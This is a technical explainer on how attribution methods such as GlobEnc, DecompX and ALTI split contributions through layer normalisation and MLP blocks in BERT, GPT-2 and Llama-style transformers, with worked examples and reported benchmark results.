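Layer normalisation acts on a whole vector, but a contribution map requires its effect on each token's part of that vector. An exact formula splits the normalised vector into one part per token. In BERT, however, applying the formula to only one of a layer's two normalisations can produce a much worse map than ignoring both.

### Splitting a normalised sum

Suppose the vector $y$ at one position is a sum of contributions $y_j$, one for each source token, with the residual connection counted as part of the token's own contribution. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so centring $y$ is the same as centring each contribution separately. The remaining steps divide everything by one number and multiply each dimension by its gain, so they also work on each contribution separately. Kobayashi and colleagues used this in 2021 to split the output of BERT's attention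 block:

$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_j g_y(y_j) + \beta, \qquad g_y(y_j) = \frac{y_j - \mu(y_j)}{\sigma(y)} \odot \gamma$$

These maps leave out the offset $\beta$ because it does not come from any token. They divide each contribution by the standard deviation of the whole sum. Dividing each by its own standard deviation would make all the contributions the same length, apart from the effect of the gains, and erase the differences that the maps should show.

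The division scales all contributions at a position by the same factor, so it cannot change their relative shares. Centring can change them, because it removes whatever a contribution adds equally to every dimension. For example, it turns the vector (5, 5, 5), which has length 8.7, into zero. The gains can also change the shares, because they scale each dimension differently and different contributions are large in different dimensions.

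Take two contributions, A = (3, −1.5, −1.5) and B = (0, 1, −1). Both already have a mean of zero, and the standard deviation of their sum is 2.27. Let the gains be (0.1, 1, 1):

| Stage | Length of A | Length of B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before normalisation | 3.67 | 1.41 | 72% |
| After the division | 1.62 | 0.62 | 72% |
| After the gains | 0.94 | 0.62 | 60% |

A loses share because most of its length lies in the dimension with the small gain. Including the first normalisation similarly lowers the average mixing ratio in BERT-base. The division cannot cause that drop, so centring and the gains must shrink what attention brings in more than they shrink the token's own part. They also change which tokens mix most. The rank correlation between a word's mixing ratio and its place in a frequency list was −0.84 without normalisation and −0.54 with it. The negative sign means that common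 words tend to take in more context.

### One divisor in post-norm models, many in pre-norm models

A post-norm model normalises the sum of the residual vector and the attention output, so it divides both by the same number. The vectors that enter the next layer have just been normalised, so they have similar lengths, apart from the effect of the gains and offsets.

In a pre-norm model, normalisation applies only to what attention reads and not to the residual vector:

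$$y_i = x_i + \sum_h\sum_j \alpha^h_{i,j}\, f^h\big(\mathrm{LN}(x_j)\big)$$

A pre-norm model divides each source's contribution to attention by that source's own $\sigma(x_j)$, but it does not divide the residual vector $x_i$. If a token's vector becomes ten times as long without changing direction, the token supplies no more through attention. But its residual vector is also ten times as long, so anything attention adds to it matters less. The division therefore changes the balance between attention and the residual connection.

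Vectors on the residual path can differ widely in length. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, found that attention in layer 3 of GPT-2 Medium lengthens the first token's vector from about 500 to 3,600, close to ten times the length of other tokens' vectors. If attention adds a vector of length 40, its share is 10% next to a residual vector of length 360 but about 1% next to one of length 3,600, so a fixed residual share cannot describe both positions.

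Each $x_j$ is already a mixture of several input tokens, so a map that traces contributions back to the input has to split it again. Layer normalisation divides all the parts of $x_j$ by the same $\sigma(x_j)$, so the division leaves their proportions unchanged in the input to attention. The division does change their size relative to the parts of $x_i$ on the residual path, by a different factor for each source position. The final normalisation before the output layer applies one divisor to everything at the last position, so the division cannot change which contribution to a word's score is largest.

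### How GlobEnc works

GlobEnc, which Modarressi and colleagues designed for post-norm encoders, applies the split to both normalisations in a layer. For output position $i$ and source token $j$, it works as follows:

1. Add up the vectors that token $j$ supplies through all heads. If $j = i$, add the residual vector $x_i$ as well.
2. Apply the split of the first normalisation. The result is $z_{i\leftarrow j}$, token $j$'s part of the attention block's output.
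3. Carry this part along the second residual connection, skipping the MLP block.
4. Apply the split of the second normalisation, with the standard deviation of the model's real vector, $z_i + u_i$. This vector includes the MLP block's output $u_i$.
5. Record the length of the result as entry $(i,j)$ of the layer's matrix.

Steps 3 to 5 amount to the following formula, where $\gamma_2$ is the gain of the second normalisation:

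$$N_{ij} = \left\lVert \frac{z_{i\leftarrow j} - \mu(z_{i\leftarrow j})}{\sigma(z_i + u_i)} \odot \gamma_2 \right\rVert$$

The method then multiplies the layers' matrices together without adding the identity matrix, as in ALTI. The published formula doesn't rescale the rows to sum to 1, so a position with a larger row total counts for more in the next layer.

Modarressi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base to classify film reviews (SST-2), decide whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and detect hate speech (HateXplain). They compared the classification token's row in the GlobEnc map with gradient saliency, then did the same for simpler maps that leave out parts of GlobEnc. The table shows average rank correlations for these maps, all of which combine layers by multiplication.

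| Scores within a layer | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, residual fixed at one half (rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured mixing ratio | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Vector lengths, residual fixed at one half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, measured residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
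| The same with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Most of the improvement over rollout comes from the value vectors and the measured residual. Including both normalisations adds only 0.03 to 0.06, but including just the first lowers the correlation to rollout's level. The same drop occurred in BERT-large, a larger model, and in ELECTRA, an encoder with a different training task. On MNLI, the correlation for BERT-large was 0.66 without normalisation, −0.35 with just the first and 0.77 with both. For ELECTRA, it was 0.54, −0.16 and 0.68.

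Multiplying the layers together also brought GlobEnc's scores closer to saliency. On SST-2, the correlation was 0.41 for the last layer alone and 0.77 for the product of all twelve layers. It was −0.47 in the first layer, but the product had already reached 0.74 after six layers, so the later layers changed the ranking only slightly. In the maps for individual sentences, the classification token's row at first consists mostly of the token itself and shifts to words such as "meaningful" and "waste" only in deeper layers.

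### Why half the correction is worse than none

The drop might have come from multiplying twelve matrices, so Modarressi and colleagues also checked single layers. For 256 film reviews, they measured how strongly each vector leaving a layer depends on each vector entering it, by multiplying gradients by the input vectors. The map with only the first normalisation matched these measurements clearly less well than the maps with neither or both, so the problem arises within the layer.

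Modarressi and colleagues explain this by the learned gains, which are far from the average in a few dimensions. They counted a gain as an outlier if it was at least three standard deviations from the mean, and found strong negative correlations between the outlier gains of the two normalisations. One normalisation therefore tends to shrink a dimension that the other stretches. They speculate that the two effects partly cancel. If so, a map that stops after the first normalisation would measure lengths at a point where some dimensions are temporarily much too large or too small.

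In the earlier example, the first normalisation reduced A's share to 60%. Suppose that the second normalisation has gains of (3, 1, 1) and that we leave out the MLP block, as GlobEnc does. Centring changes A's direction from (0.3, −1.5, −1.5) to (1.2, −0.6, −0.6), and the gains change it to (3.6, −0.6, −0.6). B is unchanged apart from the common divisor. A's share returns to 72%, the same as before either normalisation.

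Other studies confirm that these dimensions exist and can dominate a measure of length. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, 2020) reports that dimension 557 holds the smallest value in 96.6% of BERT-base's vectors. Its gain in each layer's first normalisation is the largest of all 768 in the first three layers and among the six largest in the first ten. Setting this dimension to zero removed most of the similarity in direction between the vectors of unrelated words and left performance on three supervised tasks unchanged. A single dimension can therefore distort comparisons between vectors even if it contributes little to performance on these tasks.

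A map cannot always ignore extreme dimensions. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) studied dimensions 308 and 381 of BERT-base, which have extreme gains and offsets in the second normalisation. Setting these to zero in all layers changes only 48 numbers, but it raised the model's loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53. Changing 48 numbers in random other dimensions raised it only to 2.31. The model can learn to do without the two dimensions, since disabling them before fine-tuning lowered its score by at most about 3 points on any task, but a map of a model that still uses them has to include them.

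These studies support the idea that extreme gains matter, but the evidence for cancellation is the correlation Modarressi and colleagues measured. A more direct test would be to set the first normalisation's gains to 1 in the map and check whether its agreement with saliency returns.

Results from Ferrando and colleagues suggest that how the vectors are scored is also part of the problem. Their distance-based method, ALTI, also stops after the first normalisation, yet adding the second made almost no difference on SST-2 across ten BERT models. The vectors between the two normalisations therefore still contain the information a good map needs, but their lengths do not show it reliably. One reason may be that a large entry in an extreme dimension raises a source's ALTI score only if the output has a similar entry there.

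The size of the drop also depends on the measure used. In the deletion tests of Ferrando and colleagues, the lengths after the first normalisation did better than rollout and, on the verb task, better than GlobEnc. The tests did not include lengths without any normalisation, so we can't tell from them whether half the correction is worse than none by that measure.

### What GlobEnc leaves out

GlobEnc omits the MLP block because its activation function is non-linear, so the block's output for a sum is not the sum of its outputs for the parts. Modarressi and colleagues point out that the block still has some influence through the standard deviation in the second normalisation. But this divisor is the same for every source at a position, so it can scale a whole row of the layer's matrix but cannot change the order of the tokens within it. If the MLP block strengthens the contribution of "key"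 and weakens that of "cabinets", the layer's scores do not reflect the change.

GlobEnc, like ALTI, gives the same map for every answer. It also gives credit to long vectors that cancel each other, as other norm-based maps do.

GlobEnc cannot handle models such as Pythia and Phi-1.5, which run attention and the MLP block side by side, and Atad and colleagues left it out of their tests on these two models for this reason. Both blocks read the layer's input, and their outputs go straight onto the residual path:

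$$x_i^{\text{next}} = x_i + a_i + u_i$$

The fourth step does not apply because no normalisation follows the attention output within the layer. An ordinary pre-norm decoder does normalise after attention, but only the MLP block uses the result, so there is little reason to include this normalisation in a method that skips the MLP block.

### RMSNorm in current decoders

Llama, Mistral and Qwen use RMSNorm, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a simplification of layer normalisation. It doesn't centre the vector or add an offset. For a vector with $d$ entries, it is:

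$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(y) = \frac{y}{\mathrm{RMS}(y)} \odot \gamma, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(y) = \sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^d y_k^2}$$

The split is also simpler, because each contribution is divided by the RMS of the whole sum and multiplied by the gains, leaving no offset.

The gains also cause less trouble in pre-norm models, which apply them only to each block's input and never to the residual path. Baroni and colleagues explain that software can merge the centring, gains and offsets into neighbouring weight matrices without changing the model's output, leaving only the division. A map that measures contributions after the output projection already includes the effect of the gains, and it never has to measure between two sets of gains that oppose each other. But extreme dimensions can still distort lengths. Kovaleva and colleagues found a similar phenomenon in GPT-2, a pre-norm model, in the last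 linear map of the MLP block.

*Saliency-R1* (2026) uses the split to measure how much each part of an image contributes to a model's answer. It treats the final RMSNorm as linear and so applies it to each contribution separately. This is valid only if every contribution is divided by the root mean square of the whole vector.

Methods that pass scores backwards through a network also fix the divisor. If the divisor is allowed to vary, doubling a vector leaves its normalised version unchanged, so the gradient along the vector is zero. If each source's score is its contribution multiplied by the gradient, the scores of all sources then add up to zero, whatever the model predicts. With a fixed divisor, they add up to the output score, apart from offsets. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that this takes only a small change to the code,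 so that the standard deviation is treated as a constant when computing gradients.

Fixing the divisor is now common. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists two transformer methods that hold both the attention weights and the normalisation statistics fixed. *HiLRP* (2026), a method for image models, stops with an error if any input-dependent normalisation still runs in its ordinary form. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) passes each dimension's relevance through normalisation unchanged, which it describes as an approximation. For RMSNorm, this rule gives the same result as fixing the divisor, because each output dimension depends on only one input dimension once the divisor is fixed, but the results can differ for ordinary layer normalisation because centring mixes the dimensions.

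### What a fixed divisor gets wrong

The split describes one forward pass exactly, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing a contribution, because the removal changes the divisor for all the others. In the example with A and B, removing A lowers the standard deviation from 2.27 to 0.82, which makes B's part of the normalised vector 2.8 times as long, although B has not changed.

Baroni and colleagues measured this error at the final normalisation of GPT-2 Small. For 1,000 texts of 512 tokens, they estimated how much each attention head adds directly to the score of the correct next token, holding the divisor fixed. They then subtracted the head's output from the final vector, normalised the result again and recorded the actual change in the score. The estimates were off by 49% of the average effect. The ratio of estimated to actual change varied, so rescaling the estimates would not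 remove the errors. The study scored attention heads rather than input tokens, but a token map that fixes the divisor makes the same simplification at every normalisation.

The researchers also removed the division by replacing the standard deviation with a constant in one normalisation at a time, fine-tuning the model after each replacement. The error fell to zero, as it must when the final step is linear. This reduced accuracy only slightly. In GPT-2 XL, the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, the loss rose by about 0.03. Removing the division also changed how the model processes its first token. In GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's vector stayed between about 300 and 500 in all layers, and the share of heads that give this token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55% to 45%. Maps of the altered model may therefore differ from maps of the original for reasons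 other than the missing division.

Removing the division did not make attribution patching more accurate for GPT-2 Small in a test on 480 prompts. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if a vector inside the model came from a different text. Baroni and colleagues conclude that other non-linear parts of the model probably cause the errors in these estimates. *RelP* (2025) reports more faithful results from replacing the plain gradients in attribution patching with propagation rules for the model's different components, including the activation functions in the MLP blocks.

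## MLP blocks

An MLP block cannot bring in information from another token, but it can change how much each token contributes to the mixture it receives. To include this effect, a map has to divide the output of a non-linear function among the tokens. Several methods use the same rule for this. The rule's scores always add up to the right total, but a token that switches off part of the block may get no credit for it.

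### How the block changes the mixture

The block's first linear map turns its input into a longer list of numbers, one for each hidden unit (3,072 per layer in BERT-base). The activation function then acts on each number separately.

The simplest activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the vector at the position of "cabinets" is (1, 2), the sum of (1, 0) from "key" and (0, 2) from "cabinets". Measured by length, "key" makes up a third of this mixture. The vector then enters an MLP block with two ReLU units. The first unit reads the first entry and adds three times its output to that entry. The second unit reads the negative of the second entry, −2, so it outputs zero. The block's output is therefore (3, 0), and the residual connection adds this to the original vector to give (4, 2). "Key" now makes up two thirds of the mixture,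 although no information has moved between positions.

A linear block could also stretch one part more than another, but it would stretch the same directions in every text. An activation function makes the effect depend on the input. If the second entry had been −2, unit 2 would have switched on and could have strengthened "cabinets" instead.

In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) give examples of MLP blocks amplifying one token's contribution to another. In the sentence "Tokyo is the capital of [MASK]", the MLP block in BERT's last layer amplifies the contribution of "Tokyo" to the masked position. In "She loves math rather than engaging in", the block in GPT-2's third layer amplifies the contribution of "rather" to "than". They also point out that MLP blocks hold about two thirds of the parameters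 in a typical layer, so a map that skips them leaves out most of that layer's parameters.

### Why there is no exact split

Let $p_j$ be token $j$'s contribution to the input of one hidden unit, and let $p$ be the sum of all contributions. An exact split would need the activation function $\phi$ to satisfy:

$$\phi\Big(\sum_j p_j\Big) = \sum_j \phi(p_j)$$

The only continuous functions for which f(a + b) always equals f(a) + f(b) are straight lines through the origin, and an activation function can't be a straight line if it is to be useful. If two tokens contribute 3 and −1, ReLU gives 2 when applied to their sum, but 3 + 0 = 3 when applied to each separately. The difference of 1 comes from the two tokens together, and nothing in the network assigns it to either of them.

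A method therefore has to adopt a convention. The usual requirement is completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the unit's real output, but many different rules satisfy it.

### One rule in three forms

Kobayashi and colleagues use integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. All contributions grow together from zero to their actual values, so at step $s$ of the path, token $j$ contributes $s\,p_j$ and the unit's input is $s\,p$. The unit depends only on this sum, so its output has the same derivative, $\phi'(sp)$, with respect to every contribution. Token $j$'s score is then:

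$$h_j = p_j\int_0^1 \phi'(s\,p)\,ds = p_j\,\frac{\phi(p)-\phi(0)}{p} = p_j\,\frac{\phi(p)}{p}$$

The last step requires $\phi(0) = 0$, which holds for ReLU and for GELU, the smoother function used in BERT and GPT-2. If $p$ is zero, the ratio is replaced by its limit, $\phi'(0)$.

DecompX replaces the activation function with a straight line through the origin and the point $(p, \phi(p))$. The slope is $\phi(p)/p$, so each contribution $p_j$ again becomes $p_j\,\phi(p)/p$. TensorLens gets the same result by writing $\phi(p)$ as $p$ times the ratio $\phi(p)/p$ and holding the ratio fixed.

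For a single activation, the three methods therefore give identical scores. Kobayashi and colleagues call the DecompX version a coarse approximation, in contrast to their own exact decomposition, and leave the effect of this difference to future work, but there is no difference at this step. Their numerical integration is also unnecessary, since one division per unit gives the same answer. Dropping it would remove part of the computation that they expect to be a problem in models with billions of parameters, though computing a separate vector for every pair of tokens would still be demanding.

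The rule also doesn't need the second of DecompX's two assumptions, that the activation function always increases. GELU decreases slightly over part of its negative range, but the scores still add up correctly. Modarressi and colleagues ignore this decrease because the values there are small.

For GELU, the ratio $\phi(p)/p$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $p$. The rule therefore passes on 98% of each contribution to a unit when the unit's input is 2, half when it is close to 0, and 2% when it is −2.

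The ratio was in use well before these methods. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that a standard form of layer-wise relevance propagation amounts to replacing each activation's gradient with this ratio. They also found that the method fails for functions that do not pass through the origin, such as the sigmoid, because the ratio becomes extremely large near $p = 0$ and a few inputs receive almost all of the attribution.

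The three forms can disagree in the gated MLP blocks of Llama and many other current decoders. A gated unit computes two linear functions of the same vector, $p$ and $q$, and outputs $\phi(p)\,q$, where $\phi$ is the activation function. Suppose that $\phi$ is ReLU, token A supplies all of $p = 2$, and token B supplies all of $q = 3$. The output is 6. Holding the activation fixed gives all 6 to B, while integrated gradients from zero gives 3 to each token. Kobayashi and colleagues list SwiGLU, the gated design in Llama, among the functions their method covers, but the simple ratio rule does not specify how to divide a product. The formulas for DecompX and TensorLens describe a block without a gate.

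### Who gets the bias

A unit's input also includes a bias $b$, a learned constant that doesn't come from any token, so $p = b + \sum_j p_j$. The ratio $\phi(p)/p$ uses this full input. The methods differ in how they handle the bias's share, $b\,\phi(p)/p$.

Kobayashi and colleagues keep it in a separate term outside the map. So does TensorLens, although Atad and colleagues drop this term in their deletion tests. DecompX shares out every bias in the model among the tokens. If $v_k$ is token $k$'s part of the vector to which the model adds a bias vector $\mathbf{b}$, the token receives this fraction of the bias:

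$$\omega_k = \frac{|\mathbf{b}\cdot v_k|}{\sum_m |\mathbf{b}\cdot v_m|}$$

The idea is that a bias most affects the parts that are long and lie along the same line. But the absolute values can have an odd effect. Take a single ReLU unit with contributions of 3 and −1 and a bias of 6:

| Treatment of the bias | Token 1 | Token 2 | Separate bias term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate term (Kobayashi and colleagues, TensorLens) | 3 | −1 | 6 | 8 |
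| Shared among the tokens (DecompX) | 7.5 | 0.5 | none | 8 |

Token 2 lowers the unit's input but gets a positive score. In a real model, the fractions depend on whole vectors, so the effect on any one unit is less direct.

Modarressi and colleagues found that including the biases made only a slight difference in deletion tests on BERT. In one example, the tokens ranked in the same order with and without them. They include the biases mainly because the token scores then add up to the model's score for a class, so a positive score can be read as support for that class and a negative one as opposition. Without the biases, special tokens such as [SEP] received too much weight. The deletion tests could not measure this improvement because they never mask special tokens.

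Another option is to keep the bias fixed and let only the tokens' contributions grow from zero. DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares each unit with its state for a reference input, does this. If two tokens contribute 3 and 1 and the bias is −2, the ratio rule assigns 3 and 1 to the tokens and −2 to the bias. With the bias fixed, the unit's output rises from 0 to 2 as the tokens' total contribution grows from 0 to 4, so the tokens get 1.5 and 0.5. Ancona and colleagues show that the two approaches agree if the network has no biases and its activation functions pass through the origin. BERT and GPT-2 have biases, so the choice of baseline affects their maps.

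### When a token switches a unit off

A ReLU unit might support a positive verdict on a film. In the phrase "not good", suppose "good" contributes 1 to the unit's input and "not" contributes −3. The sum is −2, so the output and the ratio are both zero, and the rule gives each word a score of zero. Without "not", the unit's input and output would both be 1, so the zero score for "not" fails to reflect that it blocked the positive signal.

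The table compares the rule with each word's effect, which is the actual output minus the output without that word. It also includes each word's Shapley value, which is the word's effect averaged over the two orders in which the words can be added.

| Word | Contribution | Ratio rule, ReLU | Effect of presence, ReLU | Shapley value, ReLU | Ratio rule, GELU | Effect of presence, GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
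| "good" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| "not" | −3 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.07 | −0.89 |

With GELU the failure is less severe, but "not" still gets less than a tenth of its actual effect. The failure comes from the path that integrated gradients follows. As both contributions grow together, the unit's input moves straight from 0 to −2 and never enters the range where the unit is on. Completeness is not the cause, because the two Shapley values also add up to the output of zero.

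The rule can also give a token too much credit. If two tokens contribute 3 and −2, the output is 1 and their scores are 3 and −2, but removing the first token lowers the output by only 1. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) argues more generally that gradient-based scores fail to capture such conflicts between inputs and can become far too large.

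How much this distorts a whole map depends on the other units. "Not" may also switch on units that lower the positive score, and the rule would credit it for those. But if a word affects the model mainly by switching units off, the map will understate that word's importance, and a deletion test should reveal the error.

Atad and colleagues say they chose this rule for its simplicity, not because it gives the best approximation. Modarressi and colleagues, who also use it, say that a separate slope for each contribution might be more accurate but would need more justification.

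Shapley values would need far more computation than integrated gradients. Kobayashi and colleagues tried three ways to calculate them on BERT-tiny, and each took over 15 minutes for a text of 15 tokens, while integrated gradients took less than a second. On ten short texts, both approaches gave similar average changes in the maps. This is weak evidence about the failure case, because an average over a whole map can hide errors in the scores of a few suppressing words.

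### What the block does to maps of BERT and GPT-2

Kobayashi and colleagues used the rule to measure how much each component changes the map of a single layer. They calculated one map from vector lengths just before the component and another from those just after it, then subtracted the rank correlation between the two maps from 1. A result of 0 means that the component did not change the ranking of the map's entries. Their main results come from 992 Wikipedia excerpts.

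| Measurement | BERT-base | GPT-2 (117 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Average change from the MLP block | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| The same without the 1% of dimensions with the smallest gains | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Average change from normalisation | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Layers where the MLP block changes most | 3 and 9–11 | early layers |

The normalisation that follows the MLP block in BERT and precedes it in GPT-2 changes the map more than the block itself does. The researchers found similar patterns in other sizes of BERT, in RoBERTa and in OPT-125M, but all of these models are small by current standards.

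They then looked for the pairs of tokens whose entries grew most in the MLP block. In BERT, these included "soap" contributing to "opera" in the first layer and "colin" contributing to "fleming" in layer 6. In layer 11, eight of the top ten pairs were repetitions of the same word, such as one "highway" contributing to another. GPT-2's first layer joined word pieces such as "stud" and "ies", while many of the top pairs in its last layers have no obvious connection.

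In BERT, a pair's amplification correlated only weakly (0.06 to 0.14) with how strongly its two words tend to occur together, so co-occurrence alone does not explain the pattern. The categories are less certain, because one of the researchers labelled the pairs by hand, and only the top 50 in each layer.

Much of the MLP block's change disappears before the next attention block. One reason is the residual connection, which in most layers adds back a vector more than twice as long as the MLP block's output. The residual connection has less influence in BERT's layers 10 and 11 and in GPT-2's early layers, where the MLP block has some of its largest effects.

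Normalisation also cancels part of the change. The MLP block's output is extremely large in a few dimensions, and normalisation's learned gains tend to shrink those dimensions. In the layers where the block matters most, the correlation between a dimension's gain and its average size in the output was between −0.45 and −0.78 in BERT-base and between −0.22 and −0.59 in GPT-2, but much weaker in RoBERTa. Leaving out the 1% of dimensions with the smallest gains, about 8 of 768, removed more than half of the block's measured effect in BERT and nearly all of it in GPT-2.

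The large initial changes may therefore come partly from measuring vector length, as in the GlobEnc map that stopped between two normalisations. A map that includes the MLP block should also include the next normalisation. In GPT-2, however, the large entries also remain on the unnormalised residual path, so the cancellation is less complete than in BERT.

If the layer undoes much of the MLP block's effect, adding the block to an existing map should help only a little. Modarressi and colleagues tested this by adding it to GlobEnc, again on BERT. When they masked the highest-scoring tokens, the average drop in the predicted class's probability rose from 0.307 to 0.326 on film reviews, from 0.498 to 0.533 on MNLI, and only from 0.401 to 0.406 on HateXplain. The gains were small on all three datasets. GlobEnc may hide some of what the block does, because it reduces each layer to a table of lengths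 before combining the layers. DecompX carries full vectors through the model instead, and removing the block from it clearly lowered its score.

### Scoring the block without splitting it

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) represents a decoder as a graph whose nodes are the token vectors after each attention block and after each layer. Two edges join these nodes at every position, one for the MLP block's output $u_i$ and one for the residual connection, which carries $y_i$. This avoids dividing the activation among tokens. The method starts from the final vector and works backwards, keeping only edges whose importance exceeds a threshold.

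Importance follows ALTI's rule, which scores a vector by its Manhattan distance from the sum. With only two vectors, the distance from one of them to the sum is simply the length of the other, so before rescaling the scores are:

$$\text{MLP: } \max\left(0,\; \lVert y_i + u_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i\rVert_1\right), \qquad \text{residual: } \max\left(0,\; \lVert y_i + u_i\rVert_1 - \lVert u_i\rVert_1\right)$$

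In the "key" and "cabinets" example, $y_i$ is (1, 2) and $u_i$ is (3, 0). Both scores are 3, so each edge gets half the importance. This split shows that the block mattered, but not that it doubled the share of "key". The MLP block also scores above zero only if it makes the vector longer, so a block that erases information from the residual path can appear to do nothing.

Ferrando and Voita found that MLP blocks in Llama 2 7B were most important in the lower layers and became less important higher up, except for the last block, which was highly important. That block mattered much less for non-English text. On addition and subtraction problems, MLP importance fell to zero in some layers, which could mean that the blocks added little or that they shortened the vector. An MLP block usually scores higher than an attention head, but the comparison is uneven because the method splits the attention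 block into heads and leaves the MLP block whole.

The approach is fast because it needs only one forward pass. On a batch of 50 examples it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for a method that repeatedly replaces parts of the computation and checks the effect. This makes it practical for finding which components matter in larger models, but a map of input tokens still requires a way to trace contributions through the MLP block.

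Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, short for Layer-wise Integrated Gradients, divide each BERT layer into two stages and apply integrated gradients to each. The attention stage gives the share $a^h_{ij}$ of token $j$ in the output of head $h$ at position $i$. The stage that they call MLP runs from the head outputs to the end of the layer, so it also includes the output projection and both normalisations. It gives the share $m^h_i$ of each head in the position's new vector. Multiplying the shares and adding over the heads gives the layer's map:

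$$C_{ij} = \sum_h a^h_{ij}\, m^h_i$$

Suppose "key" has a share of 0.8 in one head and 0.3 in another. If the later stage gives these heads shares of 0.75 and 0.25, "key" contributes 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.675. In the map, the MLP block can therefore strengthen a token by giving more weight to the heads where it has a large share. But it multiplies every token's share in a head by the same factor, so the map cannot show the block amplifying "key" over "cabinets" within one head.

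LIG has an advantage in the attention stage because it recalculates the attention weights along the path instead of holding them fixed. Its scores can therefore include the effect of one token drawing attention away from another.

To check the method, Suzuki and colleagues compared its maps with integrated gradients for the whole layer at once, using 1,700 sentences and BERT-base. When the baseline for every token was the output token's vector, the smallest distance between the two lists of shares was 0.214. With a baseline of zero, it was 0.769. They warn that distances for different baselines are not comparable, but the residual connection may explain part of the gap. The later stage holds the residual vector fixed and gives it no share, whereas integrated gradients for the whole layer gives it a share when the baseline is zero. The comparison tests only whether two versions of integrated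 gradients agree, and they did not check either version by removing tokens.

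## Treating the whole model as one linear operator

GlobEnc and ALTI split each layer's vectors into contributions from each token, but they reduce these to one number per pair of tokens before combining the layers. DecompX and TensorLens do that reduction only after combining the layers. They hold the attention weights, normalisation scales and activation ratios at their values for one input, which turns the model into a linear map. This frozen linearisation reproduces the output for that input exactly. It does not predict how the output would respond to a different input, and it leaves out every effect a token has on the attention weights.

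### What single numbers lose between layers

Suppose a model predicts from position 3, and in layer 1 "key" supplies the same vector $v$ to positions 2 and 3. In layer 2, position 3 keeps its $v$ on the residual path and also attends to position 2, where the head's projections turn the stored $v$ into $-v$. The two vectors cancel, so the final vector contains nothing from "key".

Rollout multiplies and adds positive shares, so it cannot register the cancellation. If "key" has a share of 0.3 at both positions after layer 1, and position 3 gives 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to position 2 in layer 2, "key" receives:

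$$0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.3$$

Replacing the attention weights with vector lengths would not help, because lengths are positive too. Csordás and colleagues' results for the first half of Llama 3.1 70B suggest that this kind of cancellation is a real possibility in trained models.

A single number also doesn't show which parts of a vector a later layer can read. In the earlier example, the vector (1, 2) is the sum of (1, 0) from "key" and (0, 2) from "cabinets", so "key" supplied one third by length. If a head in the next layer reads only the first entry, everything it collects from this position comes from "key", but multiplying the tables still gives "key" one third of the credit.

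### How DecompX carries vectors through the model

Modarressi and colleagues avoid both errors by keeping a separate vector for every pair of an output position $i$ and an input token $k$. At each layer, these vectors add up to the model's real vector:

$$x_i^{\,l} = \sum_k x_{i\leftarrow k}^{\,l}$$

At the input, each token's vector belongs entirely to that token. DecompX then repeats the following steps in every layer:

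1. Apply the attention block to the separate vectors, using the model's real attention weights. Token $k$'s part of the attention output is $a_{i\leftarrow k} = \sum_h\sum_j \alpha^h_{i,j}\,x_{j\leftarrow k} W_V^h W_O^h$, plus a share of the biases.
2. Add token $k$'s part of the residual vector, and normalise the sum with the standard deviation of the whole vector.
3. Pass each part through the MLP block by multiplying it at every hidden unit by the ratio of the unit's output to its input.
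4. Add the second residual connection and normalise again.

In the example with $v$ and $-v$, the first two steps add the vectors and give zero. The method needs more storage, since a text of 128 tokens requires 16,384 vectors per layer instead of 128.

After the last layer, DecompX sends the classification token's parts through the classifier itself, which in BERT has two linear maps with an activation function between them. Each token ends up with one number per class, and these add up to the class's score:

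$$y_c = \sum_k y_{c\leftarrow k}$$

In one example, BERT predicted that one sentence followed from another. GlobEnc and ALTI highlighted the words "or bolted", but DecompX showed that these words mattered mainly for the class "contradiction".

The total matches the score only because DecompX also divides the biases among the tokens. Modarressi and colleagues considered basing each token's share only on the angle between its vector and the bias, but then a padding token with a zero vector could receive a share.

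### Where DecompX's advantage comes from

The researchers tested DecompX on BERT models fine-tuned for SST-2, MNLI, HateXplain and QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. The table shows the average drop in the predicted class's probability when they masked the highest-scoring tokens. The last three rows each show DecompX with one part removed.

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
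|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc with the MLP block added | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without biases | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| DecompX without the MLP block | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| DecompX without the classifier | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

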